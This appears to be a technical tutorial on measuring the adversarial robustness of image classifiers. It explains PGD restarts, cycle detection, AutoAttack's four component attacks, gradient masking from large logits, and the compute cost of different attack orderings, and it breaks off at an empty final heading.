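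It is better to plot the number of misclassified images than the average loss. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), Durgule tracked 20-step PGD attacks on small networks that classify pictures of clothing. The average loss followed similar paths on adversarially trained models whose robust accuracies differed substantially. The number of steps before the first misclassification separated the models much more clearly. The networks had only two convolutional layers, so the finding may not carry over to large ones, but counting misclassified images is still the safer choice because robust accuracy depends only on that count.

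The curve can flatten even when the attack has missed some adversarial examples. Croce and Hein ran PGD for 1,000 steps at each of seven step sizes, and every run levelled off at a suboptimal loss. They conclude that the number of steps is a misleading measure of an attack's strength.

The evaluator should separately test how many restarts the attack needs. Carlini and colleagues note that at least ten random starting points have proved effective in earlier work. Running ten on the full test set takes a lot of compute, but a sample of several hundred images will usually show whether the extra starts matter. The evaluator records which starts break which images. If nearly every image is broken either by all ten starts or by none, more restarts will probably add little. If many images are broken by only one or two starts, the attack's success depends partly on luck, and the full evaluation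 needs more restarts.

When compute is limited, Gowal and colleagues suggest tuning the step size and other settings with a single start, then using the remaining compute for restarts. Tuning can matter more than the number of steps. For a model trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, the public leaderboard listed 56.53% accuracy under a 1,000-step attack. Gowal and colleagues' tuned attack also used 1,000 steps, split into 20 restarts of 50, and lowered accuracy to 54.05%.

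### Diminishing returns from restarts

Suppose that PGD finds an adversarial example for a given image from a fraction p of all random starting points. The starts are independent, so the probability that at least one of n starts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

| Share of starts that succeed | 1 start | 10 starts | 20 starts | 100 starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
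| 10% | 10% | 65.1% | 87.8% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 18.2% | 63.4% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The early starts break the images with a high p, so mostly images with a low p remain for the later starts. Each restart therefore breaks fewer images than the one before, on average, but uses the same amount of compute per remaining image.

This reasoning stops helping in the last row. An image can have adversarial examples that PGD doesn't reach from any starting point, or reaches from very few. Then p is zero or close to it, and no practical number of restarts will find an adversarial example.

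Gowal and colleagues illustrate this with an image that consists of a single number. The true class is 0. Raising the number brings class 1's score closer to class 0's, but never above it within the budget. Lowering the number can change the prediction to class 2. An ordinary attack tries to increase the score of the highest-scoring wrong class. If it starts in the upper half of the allowed range, it moves toward class 1 and gets stuck at the edge, with the image still classified correctly. If it starts in the lower half, it reaches class 2 and succeeds. Here p is 50%, and two starts succeed with probability 1 − 0.5² = 75%. In a second example, the region from which the attack moves toward class 2 is so narrow that two starts succeed only 25% of the time. An attack that targets class 2 succeeds from every starting point in both examples.

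On a CIFAR-10 model from Mądry and colleagues, a tuned PGD attack with ten starts of 20 steps left 45.18% robust accuracy. With 180 starts of 1,000 steps, or 900 times as many steps in total, PGD broke 67 more of the 10,000 images, leaving 44.51%. Gowal and colleagues then used the same compute for a version that targets each of the nine wrong classes in turn, with 20 starts per class, and robust accuracy fell to 44.05%.

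All 180 ordinary starts had therefore failed on at least 46 images that had adversarial examples. Bad luck is unlikely to explain most of these cases, because if even 2% of starts had worked on an image, the chance of 180 failures in a row would have been 2.6%.

Restarts help more on some models than on others. Gowal and colleagues also attacked a classifier of handwritten digits at ε = 0.3, with 1,800 runs of 1,000 steps for each type of attack. Ordinary PGD with random starts did slightly better than aiming at each class, reducing accuracy to 88.21% compared with 88.43%. They attribute this to a loss surface that is far less smooth than those of the CIFAR-10 models, so more starts are needed to escape local peaks.

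### 180 restarts compared with AutoAttack

*Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (Qin, Martens and colleagues, 2019) reports one of the most compute-intensive PGD evaluations in the literature. It introduces LLR, a training method that keeps a network's loss close to linear around each image. A nearly linear loss should make gradients more reliable and a weak attack nearly as effective as a strong one.

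They tested it against ordinary adversarial training and TRADES, using the same type of network for all three. The first attack in the table is plain PGD with a step size of ε/10. The second uses Adam and a decaying step size. The third also uses Adam and targets each of the nine wrong classes separately.

| Training method | 20 steps | 200 steps, 20 starts | 200 steps, 20 starts for each of nine classes |
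|---|---|---|---|
| LLR | 56.44% | 54.95% | 52.81% |
| Adversarial training | 57.94% | 55.26% | 49.79% |
| TRADES | 53.03% | 51.65% | 50.53% |

Adversarial training looks the most robust of the three under the first two attacks but is the least robust under the third. Evaluating with a moderately strong PGD attack can thus get even the ranking of models wrong.

The same thing happens in more recent work. *MemLoss* (2025), which proposes a training method that reuses old adversarial examples, reports scores for several ResNet-18 models under 40-step PGD with five restarts. A model trained with MART scored 52.71%, ahead of TRADES at 51.72%. Under AutoAttack, MART fell to 47.22% and TRADES only to 48.84%.

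The strongest attack by Qin and colleagues made 180 runs of 200 steps, so each image that survived took 36,000 steps, or about 72,000 passes. Of the 10,000 test images, 5,281 survived, and those alone took about 380 million passes.

Croce and Hein later ran AutoAttack on the LLR model and measured 52.84%, a difference of three images from 52.81%. AutoAttack makes 1,900 gradient steps per surviving image, about a nineteenth as many as the attack that gave 52.81%, plus 5,000 forward passes for its black-box component. One of its four attacks targets each of the nine wrong classes once, for 100 steps, and adjusts its step size automatically. It reached 52.85% on its own.

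Of the 49 non-random models in Croce and Hein's study, this was the only one whose originally reported score AutoAttack did not lower. Very heavy use of PGD can therefore match AutoAttack, at least when it varies its target. But most of the benefit came from the targets, not the repeated starts. Qin and colleagues used 20 starts per class instead of one, and twice as many steps, yet their attack fooled the model on only four more images than that single component did.

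This is a reason to keep the PGD stage moderate. Once a handful of restarts have been run and new ones break few additional images, the compute is better used on a different kind of attack than on another hundred restarts.

### Stopping when the attack begins to cycle

Many of the steps that PGD takes on survivors cannot change the result. Doldo and colleagues noticed that the attack often ends up cycling through the same few points. Suppose the loss keeps rising toward a peak just outside the allowed region. Each step carries the image over the edge, and the projection brings it back. Because the step size is fixed, the image can't settle at the point on the edge nearest the peak. It moves back and forth past that point until the attack runs out of steps.

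PGD with a fixed step size computes each new point from the current point alone, so if it returns to an earlier point, it will repeat the same steps from there. The run stops at the first misclassification, so the model must have classified the image correctly at every point in that loop, and no further step can succeed. The evaluator can end the run and record that the image survived the attack from that starting point.

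To detect a repeat, the program needs a record of earlier perturbations. Storing every perturbation would take too much memory, so Doldo and colleagues store a hash of each one, a short code computed from its values. Hashing all 3,072 values is slow because the data must move from the graphics processor to the main processor. Their faster version multiplies the values by a fixed list of random numbers, adds the products and hashes the sum. After each step, the program checks whether the new hash has already been stored.

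They tested the method on 12 robust models with 1,000 steps of size ε/4. Robust accuracy was identical with and without the method for each model, but the savings varied widely. The table includes a 2019 CIFAR-10 model by Carmon and colleagues, and the other names refer to network architectures. Both step counts are for an attack that stops at the first misclassification, so the savings come entirely from cycles.

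| Dataset and model | Steps without detection | Steps with detection | Saving | Mean steps per survivor with detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, Swin-L | 29.4 million | 2.6 million | 91.0% | 88 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B | 27.6 million | 16.1 million | 41.7% | 583 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 6.0 million | 0.2 million | 96.4% | 35 |
| CIFAR-10, Carmon and colleagues | 6.2 million | 3.4 million | 45.8% | 542 |
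| CIFAR-100, XCiT-L12 | 3.9 million | 0.2 million | 95.6% | 41 |
| CIFAR-100, model with the smallest saving | 4.1 million | 4.0 million | 1.7% | 983 |

Running time fell slightly less than the number of steps did, because hashing takes time. On two CIFAR-100 models where the attack rarely cycled, it became up to 2% slower.

The saving also depends on the attack's step limit. With a limit of 100 steps, the saving was between 20% and 60% for several models. A 20-step attack would save almost nothing, because even on the models where the attack cycles soonest, it takes about 35 steps on average to do so.

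The result is guaranteed to be unchanged only if the model always returns exactly the same gradient for the same image, which rules out defences that use randomness. The attack also must not use momentum or a changing step size, because the next step would then depend on more than the current point. In principle, two different perturbations could produce the same hash and end a run too soon, although this evidently did not affect the scores in these tests. An evaluator who wants certainty can continue after a match and confirm that the following points repeat as well.

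Doubling the number of steps is also a limited test because the attack can get stuck in cycles. Once it is cycling on every surviving input, the accuracy curve stays flat, no matter how many adversarial examples it has missed.

An evaluator can use the saved steps for restarts by jumping to a new random point whenever a cycle appears. Doldo and colleagues tried this with a limit of 500 steps per image. On the ResNet-18, where cycles appear after about 35 steps, that limit allows roughly 14 starts, and so about 14 times as many steps, on each image that survives. Accuracy fell only from 59.61% to 59.34%, which is 27 more images broken out of 10,000.

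Doldo and colleagues also argue that fixed-step PGD is often stronger than the automatic version in AutoAttack, but some of their evidence looks unreliable. For the model by Carmon and colleagues, they report robust accuracy of 69.35% under the automatic version and 62.02% under PGD. Croce and Hein had measured 61.47% with the automatic version on the same model, also with five runs of 100 steps. A gap of nearly eight points between two tests of the same attack suggests a fault in the newer one. The cycle detection results don't depend on that comparison, so cycle detection is still a good way to reduce the computation in long PGD runs.

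## AutoAttack: four attacks in a fixed sequence

PGD requires the evaluator to choose a loss function, step size, and number of steps and restarts, and a poor choice can make the measured robust accuracy far too high. AutoAttack removes these choices by running four attacks with settings that Croce and Hein fixed and used unchanged on every deterministic model they tested. The evaluator supplies only the model, test images, norm and budget.

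| Component | What it searches for | Effort per image |
|---|---|---|
| APGD on cross-entropy | Any wrong label | 100 steps |
| Targeted APGD on the DLR loss | Nine wrong classes in turn | 100 steps per class |
| Targeted FAB | The smallest change that alters the label, starting from nine wrong classes in turn | 100 steps per class |
| Square Attack | Any wrong label, without gradients | Up to 5,000 forward passes |

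Each attack runs only on the survivors of the attacks before it.

AutoAttack is still the usual measure of adversarial robustness in 2026. Scionis and colleagues note that RobustBench ranks its models by it, and *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes it as widely considered the most reliable benchmark. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes its popularity to fixed settings, diverse attacks and automatic convergence checks. The term "convergence checks" overstates what AutoAttack does. It monitors its own progress to adjust the step size, but it doesn't show whether more steps would have broken more images.

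### Auto-PGD and its halving rule

Auto-PGD, or APGD, is PGD with momentum and a step size that shrinks when progress stalls. Under an l-infinity budget, one step with step size η is

$$z^{(t+1)} = \Pi\big(x^{(t)} + \eta \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^{(t)}))\big)$$

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi\big(x^{(t)} + 0.75\,(z^{(t+1)} - x^{(t)}) + 0.25\,(x^{(t)} - x^{(t-1)})\big)$$

The first line is an ordinary PGD step. The second line takes three quarters of that step and adds a quarter of the previous move, which keeps the early, very long steps from changing direction too abruptly.

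The step size starts at 2ε, the full width of the allowed region, so the attack can reach any part of it early on. At certain checkpoints, the algorithm either halves the step size or leaves it unchanged. The first checkpoint comes after 22% of the steps. Each later interval is three percentage points shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of 6%. In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99.

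The algorithm halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

1. Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
2. The last checkpoint left the step size unchanged, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then.

After halving, the attack goes back to the image with the highest loss so far and continues from there. This made-up run has a budget of 8/255:

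| Checkpoint | Steps that raised the loss | New highest loss? | Decision | Step size afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | 16/255 |
| 22 | 11 of 22 | yes | halve (condition 1) | 8/255 |
| 41 | 15 of 19 | yes | keep | 8/255 |
| 57 | 13 of 16 | no | halve (condition 2) | 4/255 |
| 70 | 10 of 13 | yes | keep | 4/255 |

Between steps 41 and 57, most steps raised the loss, but three large drops cancelled the gains. Condition 2 is meant to get the attack out of the cycles that trap PGD with a fixed step size.

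The checkpoints depend on the planned length of the run, so the first 100 steps of a 1,000-step attack differ from a 100-step attack. In Croce and Hein's experiments, the loss rose more slowly in longer runs, which spend more steps exploring, but ended higher.

They also compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 l-infinity models, giving every attack 100 steps and five restarts. The six versions combined three step sizes with and without momentum. With the cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. This is a demanding comparison because an evaluator would have to run all six to find the best. APGD mostly lost on models where PGD worked best with the extreme step size of 2ε, which is a sign of gradient masking. On the Wang and Zhang defence, PGD with that step size left 61.03% robust accuracy, while APGD left 67.77%.

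### How large logits hide the gradient

A better step size doesn't help if the gradient is zero, and with the cross-entropy loss a model can produce a zero gradient just by having large scores. The class scores that a network computes are called logits. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities,

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

and the cross-entropy loss is −log p_y, where y is the true class. Its gradient with respect to the image is a weighted sum of the gradients of the logits:

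$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\, \nabla_x z_i$$

As the model grows certain of the true class, p_y approaches 1 and the other probabilities approach 0, so every weight in the sum approaches zero. Computers usually store these numbers in single precision, which rounds anything much below 10⁻⁴⁵ to zero. PGD under an l-infinity budget uses only the sign of the gradient, so a tiny gradient does no harm, but if the gradient rounds to zero, its sign is also zero and the attack stays where it is.

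Multiplying all the logits by a positive constant is enough to cause this. It leaves the order of the classes unchanged, so the model gives the same label to every possible image and has exactly the same adversarial examples. Take an image of a cat and a model with four classes:

| | Original model | Logits multiplied by 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Logits for cat, truck, dog, ship | 5, 3, 2, 1 | 500, 300, 200, 100 |
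| Probability of cat | 0.831 | 1 (rounded) |
| Weights in the cross-entropy gradient | −0.169, 0.112, 0.041, 0.015 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| DLR loss | −0.667 | −0.667 |

With the larger logits, the probability of "truck" is e^(−200), or about 10⁻⁸⁷, which single precision can't represent. With a factor of only 10, the probability of "truck" is about 2 × 10⁻⁹, which can still be stored, but even then the probability of "cat" rounds to exactly 1. The gradient therefore loses the term that lowers the score for "cat", because that term's weight becomes zero.

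The last row shows the difference of logits ratio, or DLR, which Croce and Hein designed to avoid the problem:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{z_w - z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here z_w is the highest logit of any wrong class, z₍₁₎ the highest logit overall and z₍₃₎ the third highest. In the example, the loss is (3 − 5)/(5 − 2) = −0.667 for the original model and (300 − 500)/(500 − 200) = −0.667 for the rescaled one. A constant factor cancels for every image, so the gradient with respect to the image doesn't change either. The loss lies between −1 and 0 while the model classifies the image correctly and becomes positive once it misclassifies it.

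The numerator of DLR alone is the older margin loss, also called the CW loss after Carlini and Wagner. It also avoids the softmax. Multiplying the logits by 100 makes its gradient 100 times longer without changing the signs, which has little effect on an l-infinity attack, although an extreme enough factor could still cause numerical problems. The division in DLR also serves to favour images whose label is about to change, with the two leading classes close together and the third well behind. Across the 43 models, the margin loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better. The average robust accuracy under APGD was 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the margin loss and 48.53% with DLR.

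### The model of Atzmon and colleagues

A real model with this problem comes from *Controlling Neural Level Sets* (Atzmon, Haim and colleagues, 2019). The paper's training method measures the distance from each training image to the decision boundary, the surface where the predicted label changes, and moves the boundary away if it is too close. The loss depends on the boundary's position and does not keep the logits small.

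Atzmon and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had a robust accuracy of 79.74% under twenty-step PGD with cross-entropy, close to its clean accuracy of 81.3%. The best network of the same type trained with TRADES scored 53.49%. While revising the paper, they found that their models were weak against PGD with the margin loss and added that attack to their results. It lowered their network's robust accuracy to 43.17%, below that of every adversarially trained network of the same type in their comparison. They attributed the weakness to large gradients at the decision boundary. That fits the arithmetic above, since logits that change steeply at the boundary are already far apart a short distance from it, and the softmax turns a large gap into a probability close to 1.

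Croce and Hein tested the explanation by dividing the network's logits by 10, 100 and 1,000 and running 100 steps of PGD with cross-entropy each time. Without the division, almost every entry of the gradient was zero. Dividing the logits, which doesn't change any prediction, restored the gradient and gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness. An evaluator who suspects that large logits are causing zero gradients can run the same test in a few lines of code.

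APGD doesn't fix the problem if it uses cross-entropy. It left this network with 79.67% robust accuracy, while targeted APGD with DLR left 41.16% and the full AutoAttack left 40.22%. An evaluation with cross-entropy alone would have overstated robust accuracy by more than 39 points, however many steps or restarts it used. The published figure of 43.17% was only about three points too high because it came from an evaluation that included a search for a better loss.

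### Nine targets with the DLR loss

AutoAttack's second component runs APGD toward specific wrong classes. It picks the nine wrong classes with the highest logits on the unaltered image, which on CIFAR-10 means all of them, and gives each one a run of 100 steps. For a target class t, the loss is

$$\mathrm{DLR}_t = \frac{z_t - z_y}{z_{(1)} - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(z_{(3)} + z_{(4)}\big)}$$

The denominator has to change because the target may be the class in third place. If the target were "dog", which ranks third in the example, the old denominator would give a loss of (2 − 5)/(5 − 2) = −1. The numerator and denominator would be the same expression with opposite signs, so the loss would also be −1 for every nearby image and the gradient would be zero. Averaging the third and fourth logits in the denominator prevents this, and the loss for "dog" becomes −3/3.5 = −0.857.

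On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, targeted APGD was stronger than untargeted APGD with the same kind of loss on 35 of 36 models. The largest difference was on a defence by Kim and Wang, where robust accuracy was 48.41% under the untargeted attack and 35.93% under the targeted one. The targeted attack had some advantage because it ran nine times per image instead of five. But the PGD results with 180 restarts suggest that four more untargeted runs would have closed little of the 12-point gap.

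But on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the untargeted version was often slightly stronger. Croce and Hein still chose the targeted version for every dataset because Square Attack was the strongest component on MNIST anyway.

### FAB: searching for the smallest change

PGD and APGD look for any adversarial example within a fixed budget, while the Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB) attack looks for the smallest change that alters the label. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) builds FAB on DeepFool, an older attack that moves to the nearest decision boundary and stops as soon as it crosses it.

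The targeted version of FAB considers the boundary between the true class y and one other class t, where the two logits are equal. At each step it treats the logits as linear functions of the image, which turns the boundary into a flat surface. The estimated l-infinity distance to that surface is

$$d = \frac{|z_t - z_y|}{\sum_j \big|\partial (z_t - z_y)/\partial x_j\big|}$$

Suppose the logits differ by 2 and the absolute slopes add up to 80. Changing every value by 2/80 = 0.025, or about 6.4/255, should be enough to reach the boundary. Multiplying all the logits by 100 gives 200/8,000, which is the same change. Croce and Hein proved that rescaling the logits leaves FAB's whole output unchanged.

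FAB then finds the point on the flat surface nearest the current image and the point nearest the original image. The next image is a weighted average of the two, which keeps the search from drifting away from the original. On CIFAR-10, the point nearest the original gets a weight of at most 10%, because the linear estimate is reliable only close to the current image. The attack also moves about 5% farther than the estimate requires, to make sure it crosses the boundary.

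When the model misclassifies the new image, FAB records it, shrinks the perturbation to 90% of its size and continues from there. It follows the boundary toward the original image, finding smaller and smaller perturbations. A few extra forward passes at the end refine the smallest one. AutoAttack counts the image as broken if the final perturbation is within ε.

FAB has no step size to tune, and a single run gives the robust accuracy at every budget. Croce and Hein compared attacks on six MNIST and CIFAR-10 models at five l-infinity budgets each. Average robust accuracy was 58.81% under DeepFool and 46.07% under PGD with 100 restarts. Under FAB, it was 46.18% with 10 restarts and 45.47% with 100. On a reduced version of ImageNet, PGD lowered accuracy by about one percentage point more than FAB.

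A defence that Pang and colleagues published in 2020 shows the benefit of an attack that ignores the scale of the logits. On their network without adversarial training, PGD with cross-entropy left 90.2% robust accuracy. Dividing the logits by a million reduced this to 12.9%, and also using a larger step size reduced it to 2.5%. FAB, which is unaffected by the scale, left 0.3% on the original network.

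The original, untargeted FAB computes a gradient for every class at each step, which takes too much time and memory with ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Targeted FAB needs only the gradient of one difference between logits at each step. AutoAttack runs targeted FAB with the same nine target classes as targeted APGD, and any wrong label counts as a success, even if it isn't the target.

FAB still relies on the gradients of the logits, so it fails if those gradients poorly predict how the model behaves on nearby inputs. It didn't break a single image on the k-Winners-Take-All defence.

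### Square Attack: random search without gradients

Square Attack uses only the model's scores, so masked gradients can't mislead it. It works by trial and error, as Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, explain:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, move each of the three colour channels up or down by ε at random.
2. Pick a square at a random position. For each colour channel, choose a direction at random and move all the values in the square to that end of their allowed range.
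3. Run the model once. If the gap between the true class's logit and the highest wrong logit has shrunk, keep the change. Otherwise undo it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the model misclassifies the image or the attack has used up its 5,000 forward passes.

The squares shrink on a fixed schedule. On a CIFAR-10 image, which is 32 pixels wide, they start at 29 pixels across and drop to 20 after 10 iterations, 14 after 50 and 10 after 200. By iteration 4,000 they are 4 pixels wide. The attack uses large squares to find a roughly suitable pattern quickly, then smaller ones to refine it.

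Unlike the random noise check, Square Attack moves whole blocks of pixels in the same direction and keeps only the changes that help. Blocks work well against image classifiers because convolutional filters respond to small patches of neighbouring pixels. In tests by Andriushchenko and colleagues on an ordinary ImageNet network at ε = 0.05, squares with one sign per colour took 73 forward passes on average, compared with 401 for changing the same number of pixels at scattered positions with independent signs. Starting from stripes instead of random noise cut the median from 26 passes to 11.

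On models with masked gradients, one run can replace many PGD restarts. Earlier researchers had used 10,000 restarts to break two defences on MNIST, clean logit pairing and logit squeezing.

| Attack at ε = 0.3 | Clean logit pairing | Logit squeezing |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, one run | 62.4% | 70.6% |
| PGD, 10,000 restarts | 4.1% | 5.0% |
| Square Attack, one run of up to 20,000 passes | 6.1% | 2.6% |

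Square Attack doesn't use gradients, which puts it at a disadvantage when they are useful. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues, it left 53.10% robust accuracy, compared with 44.28% for targeted APGD, which is gradient-based.

### The 2020 evaluation of published defences

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models, which always give the same answer to the same image. Most came from papers at leading machine-learning and computer-vision conferences. Developers had trained 43 against l-infinity changes and six against l2 changes. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the published figure for every model except the LLR network of Qin and colleagues. The reduction was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models, and more than 30 for eight of those.

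Six of those 13 models had almost no robustness left, with scores of 1.02% or less. The largest drop was on an MNIST defence by Taghanaki and colleagues, from 64.25% to zero. The other 35 models whose scores fell lost less than ten points each, and many of them were variations on adversarial training.

The corrected scores also changed the ranking. Zhang and Xu had reported 68.7% for their CIFAR-10 defence, the highest published figure among the 25 models at ε = 8/255. AutoAttack lowered that figure to 36.45%, well below the 44.04% for Mądry and colleagues' model, which was two years older.

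A few of the original papers used only part of the test set, Croce and Hein had to retrain some models themselves, and several research teams didn't reply or couldn't supply a model. None of this could explain gaps of 30 points, and the missing models are unlikely to have been the most robust.

The four attacks contributed very unequally:

| Component | Models on which it beat the published score | Models on which it was the strongest single attack | Largest shortfall against the strongest attack |
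|---|---|---|---|
| APGD on cross-entropy | 21 | 0 | 89 points |
| Targeted APGD on DLR | 45 | 33 | under 12 points |
| Targeted FAB | 39 | 5 | 59 points |
| Square Attack | 17 | 9 | 70 points |

On the remaining two models, targeted APGD tied with FAB or with Square Attack at zero.

**APGD on cross-entropy** had its worst result on the network by Pang and colleagues whose logits were too large. It left accuracy at 89.48%, while targeted APGD reduced it to zero. It was never the strongest attack on these models, but the ensemble includes it partly because most researchers use cross-entropy loss. This loss also gave the best results on randomised defences, where an attack has to lower the model's confidence enough to succeed despite the randomness. The attack can also break individual images that the others miss.

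Targeted APGD was the most dependable component. It handles large logits and images where an untargeted attack would move toward the wrong class. It fell furthest behind on k-Winners-Take-All, whose gradients are unreliable at any logit scale.

FAB fell furthest behind on the same defence, but it did best on several CIFAR-10 models where PGD and APGD performed poorly. On one of Wang and Zhang's defences, FAB reduced robust accuracy to 31.19%, compared with 33.61% for targeted APGD and 29.35% for all four attacks together.

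**Square Attack** exposed the weakness of k-Winners-Take-All and was the strongest attack on eight of the nine MNIST models. The 70-point shortfall matches the result for a defence by Chan and colleagues, where Square Attack left 71.43% robust accuracy and targeted APGD left 0.53%. The 70-point figure seems to cover only the models in the main results. The appendix reports a larger gap for a 2019 defence by Pang and colleagues at ε = 0.02, where Square Attack left 88.55% and targeted APGD left 0.01%.

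So three of the four attacks, used alone, would have badly misled an evaluator on at least one model. Croce and Hein observe that whenever some attacks failed dramatically, at least one other worked well. But for most models, they could compare the attacks only with one another.

One model's AutoAttack score could be checked independently. Zhang and colleagues had trained an MNIST classifier so that its robustness could be certified, and the certificates proved a robust accuracy of at least 93.32% at ε = 0.3. AutoAttack measured 93.96%, so its score was at most 0.64 points too high. Without Square Attack, the lowest score from any single attack would have been 94.88%. The small gap between AutoAttack's score and the certified bound is encouraging, although a model built for certification may well be easier to attack accurately than one that masks its gradients.

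### A minimal test

Croce and Hein write that AutoAttack should become "the minimal test for any new defense", and their own results show that it can overestimate robustness. When they ran Square Attack with 10,000 forward passes and ten restarts against k-Winners-Take-All, robust accuracy on 500 images fell to 8.0%, less than half the figure for standard AutoAttack on the full test set.

On most models the remaining error is probably far smaller. Scionis and colleagues compared AutoAttack with a large pool of newer attacks on 30 models, over a range of l-infinity budgets. Averaged over those budgets, AutoAttack reduced each model's accuracy by 98.3% to 99.9% as much as the whole pool did. They estimated its results between the budgets they tested, and the pool may miss adversarial examples. Even so, a standard adversarially trained model tested with AutoAttack is unlikely to lose many more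 points of accuracy to another general-purpose attack.

The software also has a "plus" version for evaluators with more computing time. It adds untargeted APGD on the DLR loss and untargeted FAB, and it gives the untargeted gradient attacks five starts each. An image that survives every attack takes 3,300 gradient steps, up from 1,900 in the standard version, plus the same 5,000 passes for Square Attack. The additions are most likely to help on MNIST, where untargeted attacks often did better than targeted ones, and will usually add little on CIFAR-10. They don't help against a defence whose gradients are useless, because every added attack relies on gradients.

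## The order of the attacks and the compute cost of each stage

AutoAttack runs its four attacks in sequence. The first receives every image that the model classifies correctly, and each later attack receives only the images that the earlier ones failed to break. The targeted attacks try up to nine wrong classes for each image and stop once one succeeds. The software regroups the remaining images into full batches after each attack, so having fewer images saves time.

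For a chain of m attacks, the compute in passes per test image is

$$C = \sum_{k=1}^{m} s_{k-1}\, c_k$$

where cₖ is the number of passes that attack k takes on one image, s₀ is the clean accuracy, and sₖ is the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly after the first k attacks.

Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 test images right. Attack A takes 10 passes per image and would break 400 of them, while attack B takes 100 passes and would break 450. Running A first takes 900 × 10 + 500 × 100 = 59,000 passes, or 59 per test image. Running B first gives the same final robust accuracy but takes 900 × 100 + 450 × 10 = 94,500 passes.

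### The ordering rule

Let p be the probability that an attack breaks an image it receives. For two attacks, the expected passes per image are

$$\text{A first: } c_A + (1-p_A)\,c_B \qquad\qquad \text{B first: } c_B + (1-p_B)\,c_A$$

Subtracting one from the other shows that A should go first if

$$\frac{c_A}{p_A} < \frac{c_B}{p_B}$$

This ratio is the average number of passes per broken image, so the attack with the lowest ratio should go first. The rule extends to longer chains if the attacks are independent, meaning that surviving one attack doesn't change an image's chance of surviving another. Swapping two neighbours then changes the compute of only those two, because the attacks before and after them receive the same number of images as before. An evaluator can keep swapping neighbours that are out of order, saving compute each time, until the chain runs from the lowest ratio to the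 highest.

FGSM needs very few passes per broken image. On the adversarially trained model of Mądry and colleagues, it used three passes per image and broke about 36% of the correctly classified ones, which is roughly eight passes per broken image.

To apply the rule to AutoAttack, an evaluator needs to know how many passes each component takes. APGD takes one forward and one backward pass per step, so 100 steps take 200 passes for the cross-entropy version and 1,800 for the targeted version, which runs against nine targets. FAB takes an additional forward pass per step to check the new image, so nine targets of 100 steps take 2,700 passes. Square Attack takes up to 5,000 passes.

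The success rates below are for a WideResNet-28-10 (a common type of image network) that Carmon and colleagues trained in 2019. Croce and Hein measured its clean accuracy at 89.69% and ran each attack on it separately.

| Attack | Passes per image | Share of correctly classified images broken | Passes per broken image |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD on cross-entropy | 200 | 31.2% | 640 |
| Targeted APGD | 1,800 | 33.6% | 5,400 |
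| Targeted FAB | 2,700 | 33.0% | 8,200 |
| Square Attack | 5,000 | 25.7% | 19,400 |

The rule gives AutoAttack's standard order, but the attacks are far from independent. They mostly break the same images, the ones closest to a decision boundary. If the four attacks were independent, together they would leave a robust accuracy of 20.4%, but the measured figure is 59.53%.

This matters once there are three or more attacks. For example, on a set of 100 images, attack A might use one pass per image and break images 1 to 50, while attack B uses two and breaks 1 to 49, and attack C uses ten and breaks 51 to 70. Their ratios of passes per image to fraction of images broken are 2, 4.1 and 50, so the rule would run them in the order A, B, C. If each attack runs only on the images still unbroken, this order takes 700 passes. The order A, C, B takes 660, and leaving out B takes 600 and breaks the same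 images.

It is better to recalculate the ratio after each attack, counting only successes on images that survived the earlier attacks. On the model by Carmon and colleagues, targeted APGD would take about 5,400 passes per broken image if it ran first. When it runs after APGD on cross-entropy, it takes about 50,000 passes per additional broken image. It is still the best choice for the second attack, but the ratio calculated for it alone greatly understates the compute it needs there.

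### Order on a robust model

The table applies the cost formula to the same model with the four attacks in the standard order and in reverse. Croce and Hein published a score for each attack alone and for all four together, so some of the shares after two or three attacks are estimates, with an error of at most 0.6 percentage points.

| Attack | Images received, standard order | Passes per test image | Images received, reverse order | Passes per test image |
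|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD on cross-entropy | 89.69% | 179 | 59.54% | 119 |
| Targeted APGD | 61.74% | 1,111 | 60.12% | 1,082 |
| Targeted FAB | 59.54% | 1,608 | 66.63% | 1,799 |
| Square Attack | 59.53% | 2,977 | 89.69% | 4,485 |
| Total | | 5,875 | | 7,485 |

The total for the reverse order is too high because it counts 5,000 passes even for images that Square Attack breaks early. If the images that Square Attack broke had taken no passes, the reverse order would take about 6,300 passes. The standard order therefore saves between 7% and 22%.

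Changing the order of the attacks can't save much more compute, because an image that survives every attack takes all 9,700 passes in any order. Since 59.53% of the test set survives, these images alone require an average of 5,774 passes per test image. The standard order is within 2% of that minimum.

The only way to save much compute on a robust model is to run fewer attacks. Stopping after targeted APGD would take about 1,290 passes per test image instead of 5,875. FAB and Square Attack use the remaining 78% of the passes, about 46 million on the full test set, and together they broke at most one more image.

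Square Attack alone lowers this model's accuracy by 23 points, but in fourth place it adds little because the earlier attacks have already broken almost every image it can break. An attack's contribution depends on its position in the chain, so a chained run can't show how strong the later attacks are on their own. To measure that, an evaluator has to run each attack on every correctly classified image, which takes up to 8,700 passes per test image on this model.

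### Order on a broken model

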